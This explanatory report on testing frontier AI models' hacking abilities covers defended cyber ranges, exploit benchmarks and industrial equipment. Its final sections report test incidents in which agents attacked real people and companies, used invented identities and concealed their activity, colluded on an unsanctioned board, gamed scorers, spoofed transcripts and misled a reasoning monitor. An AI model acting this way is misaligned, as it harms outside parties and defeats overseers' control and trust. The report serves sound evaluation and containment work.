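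The researchers counted all ten enterprise runs as compromised and all ten military runs as defended or drawn. On the enterprise network, the attacker took an average of 4.6 machines from the Opus defender and 9.8 from alias2-mini. It took no machines in nine of the ten military runs.

The split is slightly less clear-cut than it looks. In one enterprise run and one military run, the attacker took over two machines. The enterprise run was counted as a compromise and the military run as a defence, although neither fitted the paper's definitions. In the military run, the attacker broke through only after the defender's session had ended.

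Early detection did not predict who would win. The fastest defender noticed the attacker after about 8 minutes and still lost every machine, while defenders on the military network often took longer and lost nothing. Evaluators who reported only detection time would have ranked some of the worst defences above some of the best.

The researchers credit the military network's layout, which kept its parts well separated. They also found that the most useful defensive action was changing default passwords before the attack began. But the networks differed in other ways, including password strength, so the study can't isolate the layout's effect.

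It also cannot show how much the defenders contributed on the military network. In the earlier study, an attacker facing no defenders needed about 48 hours, spread over several sessions, to take that whole network. It took only three machines in its first session of just over four hours. Attackers with five and a half hours would therefore probably have failed to take the whole network even without defenders. Balassone and colleagues argue that longer runs would have changed nothing, because the attackers had begun to repeat themselves. But the attacker in the earlier study had also taken only part of the network by the end of its early sessions, and it later took the rest.

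Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which made both the agent framework and alias2-mini, and one works for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the networks, yet the paper declares no competing interests. It says the small model achieved the same strategic results as Opus, which is true only in that both lost every enterprise run. The small model lost more than twice as many machines as Opus.

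### Novices, and the cost of adding defenders

RAND, an American research institute, came to the question of defenders by studying people with little hacking skill. In its first study, RAND gave novices and more technical users up to eight hours to attempt a set of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges with help from the best chatbots of August 2025. The participants almost never solved the harder challenges, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference.

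In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when programs froze.

The researchers ran the agent themselves, so they showed how little guidance it needs, not how well novices would do with it. In one case, a model also saved time by using what another model had left on the target. Even so, the agent could do unaided what most people with a chatbot could not.

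The simulated networks had no active defenders. On a monitored network, a novice might not realise that the agent had set off an alarm, or know what to do about it. Defenders may also be using AI, which an attack-only test leaves out. RAND therefore called for tests with active defenders. It warned that these are much more complex and expensive to build, and that their results depend on the defenders' skill.

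Human defenders are especially expensive. According to SANS, a security training organisation, more than 4,000 experts from 41 nations took part in the Locked Shields exercise in April 2026, defending simulated national infrastructure that included real equipment. Evaluators couldn't repeat an exercise that size ten times for every new model. They could use a small team, but its members would tire and learn the attacker's habits from one run to the next. AI defenders are cheaper and easier to reset, but the score also depends on which model is defending.

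A human team may also be too slow. In a simulation described in Booz Allen's *Rewiring Cyber for AI Speed*, a security team took 45 minutes to go from an alert to an approved response, while an AI attacker took over the whole domain in six minutes. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in this comparison. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* reports that the firm has added a product to its line of AI security tools and says its own methods cut AI attackers' success by more than 95% in testing.

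If the team had noticed the attack early, the same 45 minutes would have been plenty on a network like Zero Energy, where the faster model's median run took 15.4 hours. A security team is most useful where strong protections slow the attacker down, so testing the team or the protections alone gives little evidence of how they would work together.

### Staff, cloud accounts and old systems

Staff can make a network easier to attack by opening deceptive emails and leaving passwords in documents. Against one of the undefeated military defences, the attacker sent 21 deceptive emails, but the range had no employees to fall for them, so a real organisation might have defended itself less successfully.

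Staff can hinder an attacker by reporting odd behaviour, switching computers off and changing passwords the attacker was relying on. They also make attacks harder to detect, because they set off alerts themselves when they mistype passwords or install unfamiliar programs. On a simulated network without users, almost every new alert comes from the attacker, so detection times measured there are probably too short.

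Cloud identity services, which manage a company's accounts over the internet, also help both attackers and defenders. If one account opens the email, the files and the design software, an attacker who steals it gets all three. But the IT manager can block that account everywhere at once, and the cloud provider may have better monitoring than a furniture maker could afford.

AISI has tried models on a target of this kind, a staging copy of its own cloud systems where it tests changes before they go live. The copy has the same defences and detection systems as the live version. AISI reported that all the models it used found weaknesses worth fixing, and that different models suited different approaches. Finding a weakness is easier than completing an attack, but these weaknesses were in a system that people depend on.

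Old systems often have known flaws that nobody has fixed, which helps an attacker. But they can also be so unusual that a model has little information about them, or so fragile that a careless command crashes them and alerts the staff.

Larger networks have more ways in, but also more to search. In the undefended tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, Opus 4.6 captured every flag in the four small and medium-sized networks, but only 20 of 30 in one larger network and 8 of 25 in another. Every run stopped after an hour, so the model may only have needed more time on the larger networks. Size alone evidently doesn't keep AI attackers out, since the researchers also cite a team of AI agents, ARTEMIS, that outperformed nine of ten human testers on a university network of 8,000 machines.

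*When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), published by Britain's science department (DSIT) and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also warned that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding. The British government is exploring how to use frontier models in its own cyber defence. That could show how much AI helps defenders in organisations with real staff and old systems, which tests of attackers can't measure.

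### Attacks on physical equipment

Industrial equipment is harder to simulate than an office network. Evaluators can restore a virtual computer in minutes, but not a broken motor. Real controllers also have their own settings and safety limits, which a simulation may leave out.

In October 2026 Booz Allen reported tests of frontier AI models on real equipment in an isolated laboratory in Virginia. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a mock factory with hundreds of devices, including industrial controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The models received the network's boundaries but no engineering documents or advice about industrial systems.

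The models met the objective in all eight scenarios, and in the last one they took control of a robotic arm and moved it. The test rules required a person to approve any physical action first. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) also reports this figure.

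One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. Firewalls and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found another route. They relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' normal functions, as a skilled engineer could have done. The main difference was speed, because one run combined work that would have taken several specialists days.

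Meeting all eight objectives shows that the models could do each of these things at least once, but not how often they would succeed. Eight scenarios in one laboratory can't represent every factory. The firm also chose the objectives, built the laboratory and sells protection against such attacks. Still, the tests are better evidence about physical equipment than tests on a range where everything is software.

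Another vendor, the security company Frenos, asked ten unnamed models to plan attacks on industrial systems without carrying them out. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three of them produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, compared with 36.2% for the best foreign open-weight model.

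Each model made about 252 of the 2,520 attempts at complete plans, so gaps that large can't be due to luck. But because Frenos didn't name the models, outsiders can't investigate why supposedly stronger ones did worse. A plan that looks right on paper may also fail when a controller rejects a command. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covered another report, which found that Claude could help hackers develop strategies against controllers used by water utilities.

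Real attackers have already used AI in a similar way. Pogorelec describes an intrusion into Mexican government organisations in which commercial AI identified a water-sector system as a possible route to industrial equipment. The security company Dragos, which reported the intrusion in May, found no evidence that the attacker had reached the controls.

Failed attacks on industrial systems can also cause harm. Unexpected commands can disrupt these systems, so an attacker who never gains control may still interrupt the water supply. A test that counts only completed objectives would record that as a successful defence.

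### Do missing defenders exaggerate the danger?

Current results may well overstate the danger to well-run organisations, because the models were noisy in tests with defences, and defenders can remove an attacker they notice.

But many real networks are not well monitored. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists small businesses and the ageing control systems of water and electricity utilities among the fragile parts of American cybersecurity. Sabin reports that many operators of critical services lack staff and money, and that even testing or upgrading their systems could interrupt service. For a company like Marlow & Finch, where the IT manager goes home at six, a range without defenders may be fairly realistic.

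Attackers can also choose their targets. If defenders stopped 98% of attacks, a criminal who tried 1,000 companies would still break into about 20. At $168 per attempt, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, each break-in would cost about $8,400. A spy who wants one particular company's designs can't move on to another company, so a good security team is a much bigger obstacle.

The lack of defenders in simulated networks matters most when evaluators want to know whether a model threatens a specific, well-protected target. It matters less when they estimate the harm criminals could do across thousands of ordinary companies, though that estimate also depends on how many of those companies are as poorly monitored as the simulated networks.

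## Tests on real software with no known answer

Evaluators can avoid much of the work that went into Zero Energy by testing models on software that already exists. Browsers, phones and databases are hard targets because their makers have spent years securing them. Evaluators run a copy in isolation, give the agent an objective, and use a program to check whether the agent achieved it.

Some of these tests start from a flaw that somebody has already found, and the agent has to turn it into an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Open-ended tests give the agent only a target and an objective, so it usually has to find the flaw as well.

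### From a known flaw to a working exploit

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) used 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome, Edge and similar browsers that runs the code in web pages. As an indication of the difficulty, Google offers $10,000 to the first person who turns one of these flaws into a working exploit against the version in use.

The agent has 300 turns and gets the source code of the vulnerable version, the patch that fixed it and a short description of the flaw, but no example of an exploit. An attacker is in much the same position when a security update is out but many people have not yet installed it.

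ExploitBench grades progress in 16 steps, from running the faulty code to taking full control of the program. Software checks every step, with no human or AI judge. Many checks use secret values that change each time, so an agent can't pass them by claiming success or by copying a number from a published exploit.

Many earlier benchmarks counted a crash as success, although a crash usually falls far short of control. In the May 2026 results, Mythos Preview triggered 37 of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 triggered 27, so a test that stopped there would have scored them fairly close together. But Mythos Preview took full control in 18 cases, counting the best of three attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so once, and only with OpenAI's own scaffold, and the other seven models never did.

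*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers far more software. Of its 898 tasks, 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but normally not the patch. It succeeds if it retrieves a hidden flag and an AI judge confirms that it used the flaw it was given.

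Mythos Preview retrieved 226 flags, but only 157 through the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 retrieved 210, including 120 through the intended flaw. In the other cases, the agent often found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the intended one. Sometimes it abandoned the intended flaw as useless and searched for another. The totals are a better guide to the danger because an attacker can use any flaw that works. For comparing models on the same task, it is better to count only the flags retrieved through the intended flaw.

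On 58 attempts labelled by human experts, one AI judge agreed with the experts every time and the other agreed 56 times. In both disagreements, the second judge wrongly accepted an exploit. It was the only judge used for Mythos Preview, so that model's count of 157 may be slightly too high.

These results come from programs with some standard defences switched off. When the researchers switched the defences on and reran the successful tasks, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. ExploitGym also leaves out Windows. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) describes a benchmark that includes the Windows kernel but tests intermediate steps rather than full control.

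### GPT-6 Astra's perfect score

Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported these scores, all from tests without production safeguards:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench with flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw and awarded full credit if any attempt took control, so Astra may have failed many individual attempts.

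OpenAI itself doubted the result, because Astra may have learned about these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to take control. ExploitGym's judge should have rejected this success. ExploitBench checks what the agent achieved, whichever flaw it used.

Lee and Brumley considered whether agents might rely on remembered answers or methods. They found 429 submissions containing fixed memory addresses, a sign of copying or guessing, and none of them earned credit. Changing the secret values can stop an agent from reusing a fixed answer, but not from remembering a method that still works. Lee and Brumley did not claim to have ruled that out.

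OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it, down from 100% on the earlier version. Memorization can't explain the whole drop, because the new test is also harder. It includes official releases of Chrome, the goal is full control, and some flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions.

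GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% is too low as well. OpenAI blamed the 300-turn limit and said the model scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is about seven times the 5.5% figure but about 3.4 times the 11.5% figure, although Astra might also have scored higher with looser limits.

During this test, Astra found and used two zero-days, flaws that the software's maintainers don't know about. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company was reporting both to the maintainers. OpenAI has not published how the flaws work.

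ExploitGym scores also vary with test conditions. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 succeeded 120 times, a score of 13.4%, but Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* later reported 25.95% for the same model. A longer time limit may explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues stopped each attempt after two hours, but found that Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well past that point.

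### How two governments used ExploitBench

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench to assess Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. NIST published the assessment on 23 July. An existing public benchmark suited this short schedule. The way Moonshot hosted the model also limited which tests the institutes could run.

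Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

ExploitBench gives credit for intermediate steps, so these percentages are not the share of flaws that a model fully exploited. Kimi K3 scored 32% without ever taking full control. The leading American models scored 76.2% and took full control on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, just under half. The partial credit was useful to the institutes because a count of complete exploits would have given Kimi K3 zero, without measuring how far it got.

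The institutes also ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, where it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. So although Kimi K3 couldn't complete a single browser exploit, it could still carry out an intrusion on a weakly defended network, where the designers had left easier weaknesses to find.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Its scores were therefore close to what any user would get, unlike those of the American models, which the institutes tested with safeguards switched off.

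### When nobody supplies the flaw

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a suite of open-ended challenges on real phones, routers, databases and other software. Irregular plants no weaknesses. It specifies the system, the objective, and the access and tools the agent starts with. For example, the agent might start as an ordinary app on a phone and have to copy a file that the app should not be able to read.

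At Marlow & Finch, evaluators might take the current version of the database program behind the showroom diary, hide a flag in it and give the agent the same access as a customer booking a visit. They would not know whether there was any way to reach the flag.

Software verifies success by checking for the flag. Experts then read the logs to see how the agent succeeded and whether unsuccessful attempts made progress. Irregular also leaves markers to help with this. For example, it might install an app with an unusual name on a phone, where a web page has no legitimate way to learn which apps are installed. If the name appears in the model's reasoning during an attack through the browser, the model has probably found an unknown flaw, even if it never reaches the objective.

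Irregular predicts the difficulty of each challenge before any model attempts it. Irregular reported these results for the two OpenAI models:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Challenges solved in total | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Scores did not fall with each level, as they would have if the predictions were accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard than on medium. Astra's total score is therefore better evidence of its improvement than its score at any one level. Experts can also misjudge the difficulty of single flaws. On one ExploitBench flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded by a route that Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had discussed and rejected as too complex.

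The elite level has only seven challenges, according to OpenAI's system card, so a score of zero is consistent with a true success rate of up to 41%.

Some challenges use old versions of software with known flaws, so the 86 solved challenges can't be counted as 86 zero-days. Irregular's published results don't show how many of Astra's successes came from those old versions, but they do describe new flaws in a widely used database, a browser and a phone.

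Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI saw successful attacks in tests where its experts could supervise Astra but not give it ideas. Astra had internet access and could run up to 64 subagents to work on parts of a task. After 29 hours it had a working exploit against a browser, but the experts then discovered that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the public version. It also took control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account, in under 12 hours.

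Partly because of these results, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold. The results also show how much can depend on a test's set-up, since Irregular tested without internet access. Neither organisation has named its hardened targets, so outsiders can't tell whether Irregular's were better protected.

### How long these tests can stay hard

Benchmarks built on known flaws don't stay hard for long. In *CyberGym*, agents must trigger 1,507 known flaws. The best agents first solved about 20% of the tasks, but Neowin reported 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. Using new, privately written programs doesn't guarantee a hard benchmark either. SRE-Bench uses such programs to avoid data contamination, and tests whether models can work out what they do without the source code. When OpenAI first included the benchmark in a system card, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four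 attempts.

Open-ended tests on current software should last longer because the targets change. When a model finds a flaw, the maintainers fix it and the next model has to find another. New releases also introduce new flaws. Some systems are far better protected than others, so evaluators can move on to harder ones without building them. Astra left 140 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges unsolved.

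An even harder test, from the security company ZeroPath, gives agents the source code of current software and checks whether they can take control of it remotely. In *Introducing CatastropheBench*, Valentine (2026) said the company designed the test so that scores would stay at zero, and would treat any other score as an incident. But as long as every model scores zero, the test cannot show which is closest to succeeding. FrontierCyber avoids this problem by including easier challenges.

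Open-ended tests could also stop being informative because the software improves. If maintainers use the same models to find and fix flaws before release, a stronger model may score lower than its predecessor did a year earlier. The score would then depend on the security of the software as much as the skill of the model.

### What evaluators lose without an answer key

A model's failure is as hard to interpret here as it was on Zero Energy, because the challenge may be impossible. ExploitGym has the same problem even though it supplies the flaws, because many flaws can crash a program without letting an attacker control it. Together, Wang and colleagues' runs solved 239 of the 898 tasks. The other 659 may include many that no attacker could solve, so Astra's 42.4% could be closer to the highest possible score than it looks.

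Evaluators also lose a fixed baseline for comparing models over time. Irregular saves a snapshot of FrontierCyber for each round of tests, with the exact software versions and scoring rules, but it still warns against comparing a model tested in June with one tested on the same snapshot in September, because flaws in the software may have become public in between. To compare a 2027 model with Astra, evaluators would have to run both at the same time, which requires OpenAI to keep Astra available. AISI, by contrast, could use its puzzles to track progress from late 2023.

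Counting zero-days is not a good substitute, because the number depends on which programs the evaluators choose, how long they search and how lucky they are. A count also gives every flaw equal weight, though some are much more serious than others. One flaw Astra found let a phone app that was allowed to read text messages change or delete them as well. Another let an attacker run commands on a database server.

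Evaluators who find a zero-day also have to handle it responsibly, which normally means telling the maintainers privately and keeping the details secret until a fix is available. Otherwise, someone could use the details to attack people who run the software. This duty can arise even when nobody was looking for new flaws. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* reports that the company's tests accidentally found three zero-days in two open-source projects, all since fixed. CyberGym led to the discovery of 34 zero-days.

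Confirming and reporting each flaw takes work, and the maintainers then have to repair it. OpenAI gave some of this work to Astra by asking it to write the reports and patches. Once a flaw has been publicly disclosed, finding it again no longer shows that a model can discover something new, so evaluators need new targets faster as models get better at finding flaws.

Until the flaws are fixed, evaluators can't publish their results in full. OpenAI's internal test, Sandbox Bench, has 22 challenges based on software similar to what the company uses. Astra solved 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. All but one of the flaws are zero-days, so OpenAI has not named the software. Outsiders can't rerun the test or judge whether the targets were typical, as they can with ExploitBench, whose code is public.

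### A new flaw is only part of an intrusion

Suppose a model finds a zero-day in the database program that Marlow & Finch runs. The flaw may not help an attacker, because the company may not use the affected feature or the database may be unreachable from outside. Irregular gives similar reasons for testing whether a model can reach an objective instead of just counting the flaws it finds.

An exploit that works in a test may fail against a real company, where the attacker might not know which software version is running. ExploitBench uses a software version set in advance, and it does not test whether the exploit could get past security software or keep the attacker's access afterwards.

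Real systems also often have several layers of protection. When Astra exploited the browser flaw in FrontierCyber, Irregular had switched off the sandbox, which isolates web page code from the rest of the computer. An attacker would normally need a second flaw to get through the sandbox.

Even a reliable exploit might give the attacker control of only the database server. The attacker would still have to gain privileges, reach the design office and copy the furniture designs. Irregular tests long operations of this kind separately, in CyScenarioBench. Many intrusions also need no new flaw. For example, Booz Allen's models got into industrial equipment mostly with default passwords.

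A zero-day is most useful to an attacker at the start of an intrusion, a stage that AISI's ranges largely leave out. It can also work against many more targets than a stolen password, which usually works at one company. A flaw in a popular database could let an attacker into thousands of companies before the maintainers fix it.

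## Keeping tested agents inside the test

An agent that can break into a copy of a browser or a company network could also break into a real one if it could reach it. Evaluators can cut the agent off from the internet, but this makes the test less realistic because attackers use the internet all the time. In the summer of 2026, AISI and several AI developers discovered that agents under test had acted against real people and companies, in some cases through connections that nobody had meant to give them.

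### Why agents had the internet

Somebody attacking Marlow & Finch would go online long before touching its network, and might read the manual for its database program, download tools and find out who runs its IT. An agent tested without an internet connection has only the tools that evaluators installed and what it learned in training. If it fails, evaluators can't tell whether an attacker using the same model with a connection would have failed too.

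AISI gave agents open internet access as standard in its cyber tests, partly so that they could download tools. The agents ran in virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems, which protected AISI but not anyone else the agents could reach online.

AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and later admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider. It had some warning. On 21 July, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* described a model that was given a hacking test made unsolvable by a configuration mistake and used an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but failed because AISI had built the systems securely. A week later, another alert turned out to be much more serious.

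### AISI's incident in July 2026

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluators began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Later that day it disabled all users' access to the models and briefed the NCSC, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*.

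When AISI reviewed the other runs, it found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122. AISI counted 19 such actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of Mythos 5 runs involved:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
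| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 researched the people who approve changes to the project, then used several invented identities to press one of these maintainers to accept the harmful code. After somebody publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. The agent also sent messages and files, some of them harmful, to real people.

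AISI found no harm from the attempts. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert, and AISI admitted that several attempts failed only because people were vigilant. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the institute had scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. These rates are hard to apply elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Resetting the range after each attempt doesn't remove what an agent has posted on the internet. Capability scores would have the same problem, because ten attempts are weaker evidence if later agents can build on earlier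 agents' work.

### What AISI thought had gone wrong

The agents were trying to solve the range, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. AISI named several things that contributed:

- The agents kept looking for a way through when the obvious routes failed, including routes that AISI had not intended.
- The task was hard, and in a number of runs a mistake in the instructions made the agent think it could only succeed by going outside the permitted scope.
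- AISI had left the internet open and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.
- AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which teaches them to respect limits, needed telling.
- The developers' safeguards were off.

The mistake in the instructions can't fully explain why agents went outside the scope, because in some runs they did so even though they had everything they needed to solve the range as intended.

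A later AISI experiment suggests that a clear prohibition would have made the attack much less likely. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the moment just before the attack on the open-source project. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 attacked in every run. When they then added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

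The prohibition stopped most of the attacks, although with only 25 runs the true rate of disobedience could be from about 3% to 31%. Mythos 5 might obey more reliably if the prohibition were in its original instructions, where evaluators would normally put it. Telling agents the rules takes little effort and is probably effective, but an evaluator running hundreds of attempts can't depend on it alone.

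### Tests that were supposed to be offline

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in its own testing. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic's models got it through a misconfiguration. In all four cases, the instructions told the model that it had no internet access. A single partner, which Forkast names as Irregular, built all the tests.

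In the case that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task.

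The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set that included this incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It used software to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access and Claude to review those, and found no other case of similar severity.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

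Anthropic's incidents show that evaluators have to check that an agent is actually offline, not just tell it so. The false statement may have made things worse, because an agent that believes it is in a sealed simulation has less reason to consider whether a server belongs to someone.

Unlike results from cyber ranges, the incidents also show that the Claude models can break into real organisations, because they got into several. But nobody chose the targets or counted the failed attempts, so the incidents can't show how often a model would succeed against a given kind of company.

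### The pause and the new rules

Anthropic paused all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, according to Forkast. AISI paused its highest-risk evaluations after its own incident and resumed most of its work around 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert. At the doubling time AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking task that models can complete grows by more than a third in nine weeks. AISI published some results from simulations during the pause, including one about GPT-6 Astra, but outside testing of the most dangerous abilities fell behind while OpenAI was preparing that model for release.

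AISI said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the three changes it promised. It tightened controls on internet access, which staff must now justify for each test. It introduced live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope. It also reassessed how it designs tests, assuming that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions.

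Live monitoring addresses the three-day delay in July. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, argued for it in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, saying that detection after the fact would not be enough. Anthropic's tests of its own monitors support his view. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour from its incidents, but a monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated.

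Redesigning the tasks is harder for the most demanding tests. AISI said it would add checks that each task can be solved by its intended route, because near-impossible tasks probably make models more likely to break the rules. But a range like Zero Energy has no intended route, and many challenges based on current software may have no solution. These tests are also the most likely to remain hard for strong models, so evaluators have to run them without knowing whether they can be solved within the rules, and need the strongest containment when they do.

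### What an offline test leaves out

AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, which protected outsiders but changed what the test measured. An offline agent can't look up an unfamiliar program, read about a recently published flaw or download a tool that the evaluators forgot to install. The evaluators can provide manuals and tools in advance, but they have to guess what the agent will need, and nobody knows that for a range with no planted attack route.

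An offline test also leaves out much of the reconnaissance stage. At Marlow & Finch, an attacker might learn from public pages who the IT manager is and which firm maintains the showroom's website. The attacker could then go through that firm instead of attacking the company directly. Evaluators can't let an agent try this on real suppliers and staff, so they have to invent them. AISI did something similar when it tested how models behave in 100 simulated scenarios where an agent could attack people unrelated to its task. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often in simulations than OpenAI's earlier models.

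Offline scores are more trustworthy in one respect, because the agent can't look up published answers. Lee and colleagues' agent often did this when it had web search. Evaluators who compare scores with and without an internet connection therefore need to distinguish useful research from copying.

Both Astra models solved Zero Energy offline, so the strongest models may lose little by working without a connection on some tasks. The restriction matters more when a model fails, because internet access might have supplied what it was missing. A compromise would be to let agents read a short list of approved sites but not post anything. The most serious actions by the agents in AISI's incident and by Mythos 5 in Anthropic's all depended on posting or sending something, so this read-only access would have prevented them while keeping part of what an attacker gets from the internet.

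### Agents that study the scoring

Evaluators also have to protect the scoring from the agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which an agent has to turn a known flaw into a working attack. OpenAI initially reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work on its premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their account.

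noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and that 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were trying to understand how the scoring program worked. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents developed a cheat for the whole benchmark within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

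A success normally sets a lower bound on a model's ability, but only if the model did the task. If an agent honestly solves 60 of 100 tasks and cheats on another 20, it has shown that it can solve 60. It might also have been able to solve some of the 20 it cheated on, so counting those as failures may understate its ability, while counting them as successes may overstate it. Agents that spend days trying to exploit the scorer also have less of their budget left for the task.

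Evaluators usually settle such cases by reading the transcripts, but noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined in the OpenAI investigation were spoofed. A spoofed transcript can make cheating look like honest work. Evaluators therefore need records that the agent can't alter, kept outside the system it is working on.

OpenAI's case was extreme, but attempts to cheat are common. AISI tested five models and ran each 475 times, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4 a cheating rate of 14.1%, which would be about 67 runs. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, which suggests that training has a large influence.

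When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, which slows its work. To the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated those results. AISI also noted that cheating had significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Agents that discount signs of reality

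Anthropic initially called its incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had regularly described the real internet as a simulation. It changed its mind after testing how they reached that conclusion. It showed the outputs from the Mythos 5 incident to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the task, and these copies were much more likely than the original to recognise signs of a real system. Mythos 5 seems to have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and it stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous proof.

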